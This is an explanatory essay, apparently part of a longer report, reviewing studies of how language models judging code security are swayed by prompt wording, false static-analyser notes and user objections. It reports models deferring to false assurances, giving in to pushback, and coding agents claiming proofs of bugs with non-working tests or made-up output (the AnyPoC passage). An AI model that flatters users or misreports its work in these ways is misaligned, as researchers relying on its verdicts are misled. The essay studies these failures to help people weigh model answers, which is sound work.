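Shahriar and colleagues used single functions, which removes the problem of very long files. Their main test gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. They varied what the prompt said about the author, how it described the task, and what verdict an earlier automated analysis had supposedly reached. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different earlier verdicts:

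| Earlier verdict in the prompt | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SAFE" | 61% | 51% | 1.19 |
| None | 73% | 63% | 1.15 |
| "VULNERABLE" | 89% | 84% | 1.07 |

With "VULNERABLE" in the prompt, the model caught 28 percentage points more of the flaws than with "SAFE", but it also flagged 32 points more of the harmless functions. The hint therefore did not make the model better at telling flawed functions from harmless ones.

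Shahriar and colleagues found that, across 48 combinations of model and prompt, each extra percentage point of detection came with an average of 0.99 extra points of false positives. Precision, the share of alarms that were real, was mostly between 0.49 and 0.55, with a few exceptions as low as 0.45 or as high as 0.61.

Half the functions were vulnerable, so a model that flagged functions at random would have a precision of 0.5, whether it flagged 50% of them or 90%. With this balance, a precision of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1 for each alarm, and 0.55 to about 1.2. Because precision stayed flat, the wording changed how many alarms the models raised, but each alarm was still about as uninformative as before. If a hint had made the models examine the code more skilfully, they would have caught more flaws without flagging equally many more harmless functions.

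The task description had the largest effect, and it moved all eight models in the same direction. Telling the models that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly cut detection by 25 points on average compared with a neutral prompt, while warning them about security breaches hardly changed it. Asking them to identify violations of secure coding guidelines raised detection by 16 points, and asking them to verify that the code followed the guidelines lowered it by 3.5.

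A researcher might reasonably choose the question about violations anyway. It produces more false alarms as well as more detections, but that may be a good trade if she can test the reported violations quickly. A "yes" to that question is still no more convincing than a "yes" to a neutral one.

The reputation of the code's author also affected verdicts, though less consistently. The five open-weight models' detection rate was about 18 points lower when the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer than when it attributed it to a new junior developer. Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no net effect, changing 12 verdicts on vulnerable functions in the expected direction and 15 in the opposite one. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing influences cancelling out, but it could also be ordinary variation between runs.

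Nor can a researcher simply discount every agreement by a fixed amount, because some models push back. When the prompt said that an earlier analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE", GPT 5.2's detection fell from 90% to 81% and its false positives fell from 86% to 78%. It had become more reluctant to flag code, with no gain in skill. GPT 5.2 also grew more suspicious when a senior security engineer had supposedly written the code. In nine vulnerable functions this turned a wrong "safe" into "vulnerable", but it correctly identified the flaw in only two of them. (The prompt limited explanations to ten words, which may have hurt.)

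These cues generally affected detection more for flaws that a model can find only by reasoning about the program's state or arithmetic than for flaws with an obvious pattern. An earlier verdict shifted detection of integer overflows by 18 points on average, compared with 9 for memory leaks. The flaw in `write_chunk` belongs to the more affected group.

### A user who insists that the code is clean

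None of these prompts had a user pressing for a particular answer. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested the effect of such pressure on the detection of code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong method. In one prompt, the user was "100% confident" that the code was clean and asked the model to confirm it. In others, the user claimed that a tool had found no warnings or that the code followed sound design principles. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, changed between 38% and 73% of their answers.

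Many of the changed answers must have been corrections. Qwen is the clearest case. When asked to find methods that depend too heavily on another class, it changed 73% of its answers and called all 175 samples clean, so it must have flagged about 127 of them under the neutral prompt. Only about 18% of the samples, or roughly 32, had any smell, so at least 95 of the 127 changes corrected false alarms. These corrections don't show good judgement, because the model also dropped every real detection. The number of changed answers is therefore a poor measure, by itself, of how much judgement the model has lost.

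All three prompts also included an instruction to answer "none", the rating for clean code. A model that complied may have been following that instruction rather than deferring to a belief, and the study can't separate the two. Because the models were so small and the flaws were in design rather than security, the result is best read as an extreme example of how a researcher who demands a particular answer may get it for every function she asks about.

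### Claims that a check is present

A researcher's belief is often more specific than "this code is safe". She may believe that line 12 checks an index, perhaps because a tool or an earlier model reported it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested claims of this kind. They gave models C and C++ functions together with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances, such as a note that line 12 checks an index when it only returns an error code, or false alarms, which reported that a check was missing when the developers had added it.

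Liu and Gao compared true and false notes about the same operations in the same functions. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. For patched functions, a false alarm raised the share it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. The alarm apparently pointed the model to the right line, where it found the check that was supposedly missing.

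The text of the model's answers fits this account. The model disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but in only 28% of its answers to false assurances. Similarly, a wrong "harmless" verdict misled Bono's email analysts, while a wrong "malicious" one mostly didn't.

After seeing the pattern in four configurations, Liu and Gao fixed a prediction and tested it on seven more models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts on vulnerable functions 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved verdicts on patched functions 6 points *away* from "vulnerable". Six of the seven models followed assurances more than alarms. The losses were large for some recent models. When the notes were false, the detection rate for vulnerable functions fell 19 points for both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged most functions regardless of the notes, much as Opus 4.5 did with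 the long files.

False alarms raised the number of flagged functions less than false assurances lowered it, which suggests that context does more than make a model more or less willing to flag code. The model can check a note about a particular line, unlike a general remark about the author, and it seems to do so mainly when the note reports a problem.

Showing the models everything the analyser had correctly found raised accuracy by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. So a researcher who pastes an earlier explanation into her question may gain little if it is right and lose a lot if it contains a wrong assurance. She often doesn't need to paste it, because the model can read the function itself.

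### Asking about one claim at a time

People test alarms more readily than assurances partly because a single input can settle an alarm. Difficulty could also explain the models' behavior, since it is easier to confirm that a check exists than to establish that none does. Liu and Gao therefore asked the DeepSeek chat model directly whether each note was true. It then refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it had mostly been able to identify the false assurances but had not checked them before being asked.

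Such a direct check can be worth far more than general agreement. The model refuted 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones, so a refutation has a likelihood ratio of 38. If an assurance had a 10% chance of being wrong, a refutation raises that chance to about 81%. The model confirmed 10% of the false assurances and 90% of the true ones, so a confirmation lowers the chance to about 1%. The ratio of 38 is rough because it depends on a handful of mistakes among 203 true assurances, but a ratio a third as large would still be useful.

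The direct check did much worse on alarms. The model refuted 79% of the false alarms but also 45% of the true ones, so a refutation multiplies the odds that an alarm is false by only about 1.8. A researcher would do better to test an alarm by running the code.

Liu and Gao's false assurances were also easier to refute than the one about `write_chunk`, because the lines they cited didn't contain the claimed check. In `write_chunk`, the cited line does compare `offset + len` with the buffer size, so a model asked whether the function checks its bounds could truthfully say yes. The researcher would have to ask about a more precise claim, such as "no 32-bit values of `offset` and `len` pass this check and write outside the buffer".

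A function also usually has more than one claim to check. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 of the vulnerable functions and every false alarm in 48 of the patched ones. It failed to refute at least one false assurance in the other 21 vulnerable functions, and one may be enough to hide a flaw.

Liu and Gao then tested whether separate checks improve the final verdict. One call to the model checked each note, and a second call judged the function, with the refuted notes listed as contradicted by the code. On functions they had not used before, the DeepSeek chat model's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. For Alibaba's Qwen-Plus it rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. The results show that the method helped DeepSeek, but they don't establish that the two models differ, because the test could easily have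 missed an improvement as small as Qwen-Plus's.

Telling the model to be careful was less reliable. Rewording each assurance as something "to verify" raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions and looked like the best of four options. On new functions the gain shrank to 7 points, from 38% to 45%, and was no longer significant. Printing the cited line next to the note didn't help either, even though the line contradicted the note. A prompt that works very well on a few functions will therefore probably work less well on others.

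Fahad and colleagues got better results with a prompt that made the model go through a checklist of evidence before giving a verdict and treat the user's statement as an unverified claim. The share of answers that changed fell to between 12% and 27% for three of the four smells but stayed above 40% for the fourth. But the prompt also dropped the instruction to answer "none", which may account for much of the improvement.

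Liu and Gao also tried having the model judge the code before it saw any notes, as a person might decide before reading advice. In an exploratory comparison, this made true notes more useful but gave little protection against false assurances.

### Agents that run the code

In all four studies, models judged code by reading it, without a debugger or access to the rest of the project. Most prompts were tested in one or two wordings, and several of the models are now old. An agent in late 2026 would usually compile and run the program and read the functions that call the code it is judging, so the exact percentages above probably don't apply to it.

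Running code makes it easier to judge whether the code is secure. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a system that attacks a function in an isolated environment and records what happens. GPT-5.2 judged security correctly 88% of the time from these records, compared with 61% from the source code. Each record covers one execution, and deciding whether that execution broke a rule is simpler than considering every possible execution.

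But being able to run code doesn't stop an agent from following a user's wrong idea. *XYEval* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) gave agents real bugs to fix, along with a plausible but wrong diagnosis such as "I think the issue is in...". On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from open-source projects, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 90.0% to 75.5% and GPT 5.5's from 80.5% to 64.0%. The wrong diagnosis replaced whatever the original report had suggested, so part of the drop may come from losing a helpful hint.

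The agents still fixed most of these bugs. Across five models and six sets of tasks, however, every score fell except one. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 63.0% on a harder collection of bugs with the wrong diagnosis and 61.5% without it. The success rates of Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 fell by about a sixth on that collection too. An instruction to watch for misleading suggestions helped only partly. Wu and colleagues tested repairs rather than vulnerability research, and both models now have successors, but a researcher who tells an agent where she thinks the flaw is should expect it to spend some effort there even if she is wrong.

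An agent's failure to trigger a suspected flaw is useful but inconclusive evidence that the flaw isn't real. *WitnessGym* (2026) asked coding agents to write and run code that exposed 900 known bugs. OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 68.9% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Code in 59.4%. Even if Codex always failed when there was no bug, a failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.31. For a researcher who had put the chance of a real flaw at 50%, a failure would lower it only to 24%.

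A claimed success can be worth even less. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyPoC*, gave agents a mixture of true and false bug reports and asked them to prove each bug with a working test. They found that ordinary agents tend to report success, sometimes with tests that don't work or made-up output. Their own system rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as agents such as Claude Code and Codex did. Even if it rejected every false report, the ordinary agents rejected only about 10% on average. If an agent claims to have proved at least 90% of false reports, its claim has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1, hardly better than Opus 4.5's agreement about the long files.

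Zhao and colleagues improved on this by dividing the work, as Liu and Gao did. One agent checks the facts in the report, another writes the test, and a third independently reruns the test and checks whether the result proves the bug. The first agent rejected one report about a Rust function because the report relied on a rule that newer documentation had changed. The system found 121 new bugs in large programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL, and developers confirmed 108 of them.

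## What it is worth when the model changes its answer

Suppose the model has told the researcher that `write_chunk` keeps every write inside the buffer. She replies, "I don't think that's right", and the model now calls the function vulnerable. The function is vulnerable, so the model has corrected itself. But it might have given the same reply if the function had been sound, and that would have been capitulation. If she had shared her suspicion before the model answered, she couldn't have seen whether it affected the answer. Because she objected afterwards, she can see that her objection changed the answer, but not why.

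The value of the reversal depends on two rates:

likelihood ratio of a reversal = chance of reversing when wrong ÷ chance of reversing when right

A reversal is evidence against the first answer only as far as the top rate exceeds the bottom one. A refusal to reverse has a ratio too, the chance of refusing when wrong divided by the chance of refusing when right. Here are three invented models, for a researcher who starts out thinking that the first answer is as likely to be wrong as right:

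| Invented model | Reverses when wrong | Reverses when right | Chance the first answer was wrong, after a reversal | The same, after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecks its work | 75% | 5% | 94% | 21% |
| Gives way | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Hardly moves | 4% | 1% | 80% | 49% |

The model that readily changes its answer when challenged corrects more of its errors than the other two, but the researcher learns almost nothing from its reversals about whether its first answer was wrong. Its refusals to change are more informative, because it rarely refuses when it is wrong. The model that hardly ever changes its answer refuses in nearly every case, so she learns almost nothing from its refusals.

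A single reversal rate doesn't separate reversals of right answers from reversals of wrong ones. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the model that rechecks its work reverses 40% of the time. A model that reversed 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones would have the same overall rate, but its reversals would be no evidence of whether its first answers were right.

Even the good model's verdicts get no more accurate overall if she challenges every assurance it gives. In the earlier example, 4 of 76 assurances were wrong. If she objects to all 76, the model corrects 3 of the 4 wrong ones but also reverses 3 or 4 of the 72 right ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect: when a model is mostly right, a small rate of harmful changes can cancel out a much larger rate of corrections. Objecting still helps her choose what to test,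 because nearly half of the functions whose verdicts are reversed are flawed, compared with 5% of the original 76.

How much more often models revise wrong answers than right ones seems to depend heavily on the task. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) asked several older models to reflect on their answers, without any objection from a user. On questions with objective answers, they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On a subjective rating task, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Even with guidance on which answers were wrong, three of the models replaced them with the right one only 17% to 37% of the time, while random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. So a reversal can be good evidence that a model's first explanation was wrong, even if it is poor evidence that the new one is right.

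### Where the tendency comes from

Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to this step in 2023. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) recounts their finding that human raters favoured agreeable answers over correct ones, as did the preference models that learn to imitate the raters. Also in 2023, Laban and colleagues asked ten models "are you sure?" across seven tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell as a result. The 46% figure comes from models that nobody would now choose for security work.

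Developers have since treated over-agreement as a fault. *LLMs in Coding and their Impact on the Commercial Software Engineering Landscape* (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model "overly eager to please". Researchers have also tried further training on synthetic examples to reduce over-agreement.

According to research summarised in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), training towards human preferences makes models yield more under sustained pushback, while larger size and training in reasoning make them yield less. But suppressing sycophancy can make a model worse at changing its mind when it gets new evidence. Training that suppresses sycophancy may therefore lower both rates in the formula, which would make reversals rarer but no more informative.

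### The same conversation with and without an objection

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports the most careful measurement on recent models. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay contained a question, an answer the model had already given, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A control left out only the user's line. Some models change their answers when merely asked again, and a reversal rate measured without the control would wrongly attribute those changes to the user's objection.

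Most of the questions were moral ones. The model read a short first-person account, such as one by someone who had poured water on an open wound to clean it, and judged whether the action was wrong or acceptable. The user then either asserted the opposite verdict, with more or less confidence, or questioned the answer without offering another. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of line added to the reversal rate for four of the models:

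| Model | User is "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict | User says "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

GPT-5 mini yielded to a stated opinion but largely ignored a bare objection, while Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. Across ten of the models, the correlation between how they ranked on yielding to opinions and how they ranked on yielding to objections averaged −0.01, so one ranking did not help predict the other. Within each kind of line, the rankings agreed well (0.82 for opinions and 0.88 for objections). The separation appeared again with 80 new stories and reworded lines.

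A researcher who tries out a model by asking "Are you sure?" therefore learns little about how it will respond to "I think this addition can wrap". "Are you sure?" was in fact one of the weakest lines, adding less than 3 points on average. (This isn't directly comparable with the 46% from 2023, which came from other tasks and had no such control.)

A researcher cannot avoid swaying the model by sounding tentative. Haiku 4.5 reversed its verdict most when the user only leaned towards the opposite one (+35.6 points) and least when the user was certain (+10.8).

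The form of the follow-up question also matters. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no after the user's statement, several models shifted towards "no" whichever way the question was phrased. Suppose a researcher objects that a write can overflow a buffer. A "no" supports her if she then asks "Does the write stay within bounds?" but contradicts her if she asks "Can the write leave the buffer?" She would do better to ask for an explanation that ends in a verdict.

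### Uncertain models and immovable ones

Huang and Zhang had asked each moral question 21 times before any user objected, which showed how settled each model's answer was. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where at least four answers had differed from the rest than on questions where all 21 had agreed. Sonnet 5 reversed almost every time on its ten least settled questions (+91.7 points). On questions it had answered identically all 21 times, the same opinion still had an effect of 17.5 points.

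*BrokenMath* (2025) found something similar in mathematics, where models were substantially more sycophantic about problems they couldn't solve. That is a problem for a vulnerability researcher, who has most reason to challenge a model on difficult code. She can check how consistent the model's answer is by asking her original question in several new chats. If it usually answers "vulnerable", its earlier assurance that the code was safe was a rare answer, and the reversal may have had little to do with her objection. When Huang and Zhang replayed one of a model's rare answers, most models tended to return to their usual one, almost regardless of what the user said.

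Two of the strongest models barely responded to the moral objections. Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable change, even where its answers were least settled. GPT-6 Astra started from its usual verdict and reversed it 2 times in 24,000. This consistency is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the models would have corrected a mistake, because the moral questions have no agreed right answers.

### Recomputing and giving way

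Huang and Zhang used questions with known answers so they could tell when a model was correcting itself and when it was giving in. They described a small program that updates two counters every round, and asked whether one counter would be above or below a given number after, say, 54 rounds. Six of the models took part. Opus 5 was too accurate for the test to be useful, and GPT-6 Astra did not take it, so the question about the two immovable models remains unanswered.

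Sonnet 4.6 usually checked its answer when the user objected. Numerical work appeared in 15% of its replies without an objection, compared with 70% to 91% after most of the civil objections. Roughly nine in ten of the replies that showed work after these objections ended on the correct side. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, this checking led Sonnet 4.6 to abandon wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones. When the user said only "I don't think your answer is right", the difference was 65 points.

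Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer when the user disagreed. In one example, the question was whether a counter was above or below 93.5 after 54 rounds. The correct value was 87. Haiku 4.5 miscalculated it as 93 but correctly answered "smaller". When the user said they were fairly confident it was larger, Haiku 4.5 said it was recalculating carefully but showed no working, gave a new value of 94 and answered "larger".

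This was typical. Under that line, 98% of its replies without visible work reversed, and when nearly every reply reverses, a reversal can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The fairly confident opinion in fact pushed Haiku 4.5 off right answers more than off wrong ones, by about 17 points. (All these margins are differences from the control, so they can't go straight into the formula, which needs the total rates.)

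GPT-5 mini changed its answers easily on moral questions but barely moved on arithmetic. How readily a model changes its answers on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to how readily it will on another, including questions about code.

The habit of looking for the work does carry over. If the model reverses on `write_chunk` and gives an offset and a length whose sum wraps, the researcher can verify the sum herself, and it no longer matters whether the model was trying to please her. If it only promises to "look again more carefully" and then gives a new verdict, she has nothing to verify. The point where the written steps stop deserves particular attention. When models recomputed from scratch, more than 98% of the replies had no mistake in the rounds they wrote out. The wrong values came from replies that stopped partway and asserted a final result.

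A detailed explanation can also make a model less likely to correct a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's answers with a complete derivation that contained one wrong round and so reached a wrong result. Sonnet 4.6 corrected it in 57% of its replies to "I don't think your answer is right" and 38% of its replies to "Are you sure?". It changed the wrong result considerably more often when there was no derivation. A model's refusal to change its answer is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right when the conversation already contains its own long, fluent explanation. A researcher may get a more independent check by rephrasing her objection as a neutral question in a new chat.

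### What an audit of a benchmark corrected

Published sycophancy scores can mislead even when the counting is accurate, because they can include corrections as well as capitulations. SycEval, a widely used benchmark from 2025, challenges models on mathematics and medical questions. According to *PARROT* (2025), it reported overall sycophancy of about 58%, but most of those changes went from a wrong answer to a right one.

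Gupta and colleagues audited another SycEval result, that models were more sycophantic when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. SycEval attributed the gap to timing, but in the weaker versions of the test, only the early objection named an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added the missing case, a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer increased how often models followed the user by between 14 and 50 points. With naming held constant, models gave way less to the early objection than to the late one in three of five comparisons, the reverse of SycEval's result.

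They tested only small open models, but they reported both directions of change, which is what the formula needs. In these multiple-choice tests, the user named the right answer when the model was wrong and a wrong answer when it was right:

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Likelihood ratio of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 59.2% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 77.8% | 43.5% | 1.8 |
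| Qwen3 4B | 42.4% | 1.0% | 42 |

Llama corrected more than twice as many errors as Qwen3, but its reversals were much weaker evidence that its first answer was wrong. Qwen3's ratio of 42 is a rough figure, since it abandoned a right answer in only about 8 of 840 attempts, but even a ratio of 10 would make its reversals strong evidence. When Qwen3 kept its answer, that was only weak evidence that the answer was right, because it also kept more than half of its wrong answers.

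The audit found a second flaw in SycEval, which adds an instruction to "just give me the correct answer" concisely to its objections. When Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction into the original question, Llama abandoned 43% of its right answers instead of 55% and corrected about as many wrong ones as before. The move made no difference for Qwen3, so the effect doesn't hold for every model. Still, a researcher who ends her objection with "just answer yes or no" leaves the model little room to show its reasoning, and she loses the best sign of a real correction.

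### Objections to finished work

An agent that has run tests should be harder to talk out of a correct result than a model answering from memory. Bui (2026) tested this with five of Google's Gemini models in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*. In one experiment, agents judged whether a code patch met each of its requirements, then read a complaint that named no failing case. Their confidence fell by about as much on requirements the patch met as on those it didn't. They withdrew 12.2% of their correct judgements that a requirement was met.

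In another experiment, which used reports and calculations, agents received either a mistaken complaint about a sound draft or a valid correction to a flawed one. They spoiled 41 of 75 sound drafts and repaired 24 of 25 flawed ones, so they were about 1.8 times as likely to change a flawed draft as a sound one (the likelihood ratio). The newest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, spoiled none of its 15 sound drafts, so the average doesn't show how much it improved on the other models.

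Before the agents saw the complaint, Bui then had them write down their main claims, the checks behind each claim and their confidence. A rule for using this record told them to keep well-supported work and to ask for details if the complaint was vague. They now spoiled only 9 of the 75 sound drafts and still repaired 23 of the 25 flawed ones, which raises the ratio to about 7.7. When they wrote the record after reading the complaint, the ratio was only about 2.1. These ratios partly reflect the messages, since only the valid corrections gave an agent something to work with. The 25 flawed drafts were also only five different drafts, each given to all five models.

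Telling agents to stand firm worked less well. In a test with equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints, stronger instructions to be stubborn made them reject more mistaken hints but also more valid ones.

A vulnerability researcher could use this method by asking, before she objects, which claims the model's verdict depends on and how it checked each one. If it reports that it tested the bounds check only with ordinary lengths, she can ask it to test unusual ones. But the record of checks is useful only if the model actually did them. On questions where the models had no tools, they often filled the record with phrases such as "checked manually".

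Repeating an objection is a worse idea. *SPINE* (2026) pressured models over many turns. Emotional appeals made them drop their position in 44% of turns, compared with 22% for messages without a fallacy. When the four models with visible reasoning conceded in their replies, their reasoning usually still contained the correct position. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that coding agents that had recognised their work was complete started editing again when users kept prompting them. A verdict the researcher gets on her fourth attempt may therefore reflect her persistence more than `write_chunk` itself.

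### Reversals on security verdicts

We have not yet found a study that measures how often models reverse a security verdict because a user objected, or how often those reversals are correct. Huang and Zhang used moral judgements and arithmetic, and judging code falls somewhere between the two. Whether an addition can wrap is arithmetic, but whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability may depend on what the developers intended.

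The closest evidence comes from a small pilot by Liu and Gao. They had a DeepSeek model judge 30 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, then asked it to reconsider its verdicts given a static analyser's concerns. It changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes turned a correct "safe" on a patched function into a false alarm. Seven changes are too few to estimate a rate, and the challenge came from a tool rather than a user pushing back. Still, the result suggests that a model that withdraws a "safe" verdict when asked to reconsider may not have found a real vulnerability.

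*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. A model repeatedly offered code as a secure way to control where a website redirects visitors, although specially written addresses could still get past the check. When the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks" or "percent-encoding bypasses", the model found and fixed the remaining weaknesses. An expert could supply such a cue, but a beginner probably couldn't. A specific objection can therefore lead to a correction, but the researchers don't report giving the same cue for code without the weakness, so we can't tell how often it would produce a false alarm.

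For `write_chunk`, a specific objection would be "What does the check do when the offset is 4,294,967,280 and the length is 32?" This question reveals her suspicion as clearly as "I think you're wrong" does, but the model's answer to it contains a calculation she can check or a test she can run.

### How people read a reversal

There is almost no evidence on how experts respond when a model changes its answer or refuses to change it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a very agreeable assistant with a less agreeable one while users looked for planted errors in machine-learning code. It found that sycophantic assistants misled users, but these users were novices.

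*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) is more informative about when people notice bad advice. Participants who never learned the right answers were persuaded as much by an adviser that had always been wrong as by one that had always been right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in a back-and-forth conversation, and only when the participant was already confident of the truth. This gives some support to the view that expertise protects against bad advice, because experts are more often confident of the truth already. It also suggests that arguing with a model won't help an expert much with the code she understands least.

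Experts may have a particular reason to overrate reversals. Suppose a skilled researcher objects to 100 of a model's verdicts in a year and is right in 90 cases, while the model reverses its answer every time. Ninety of the reversals are then correct, and the other ten replace a right answer with a wrong one. With that record, she could easily conclude that the model reconsiders well. But the model reverses whether or not she is right, so its reversals have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are correct only as often as she is.
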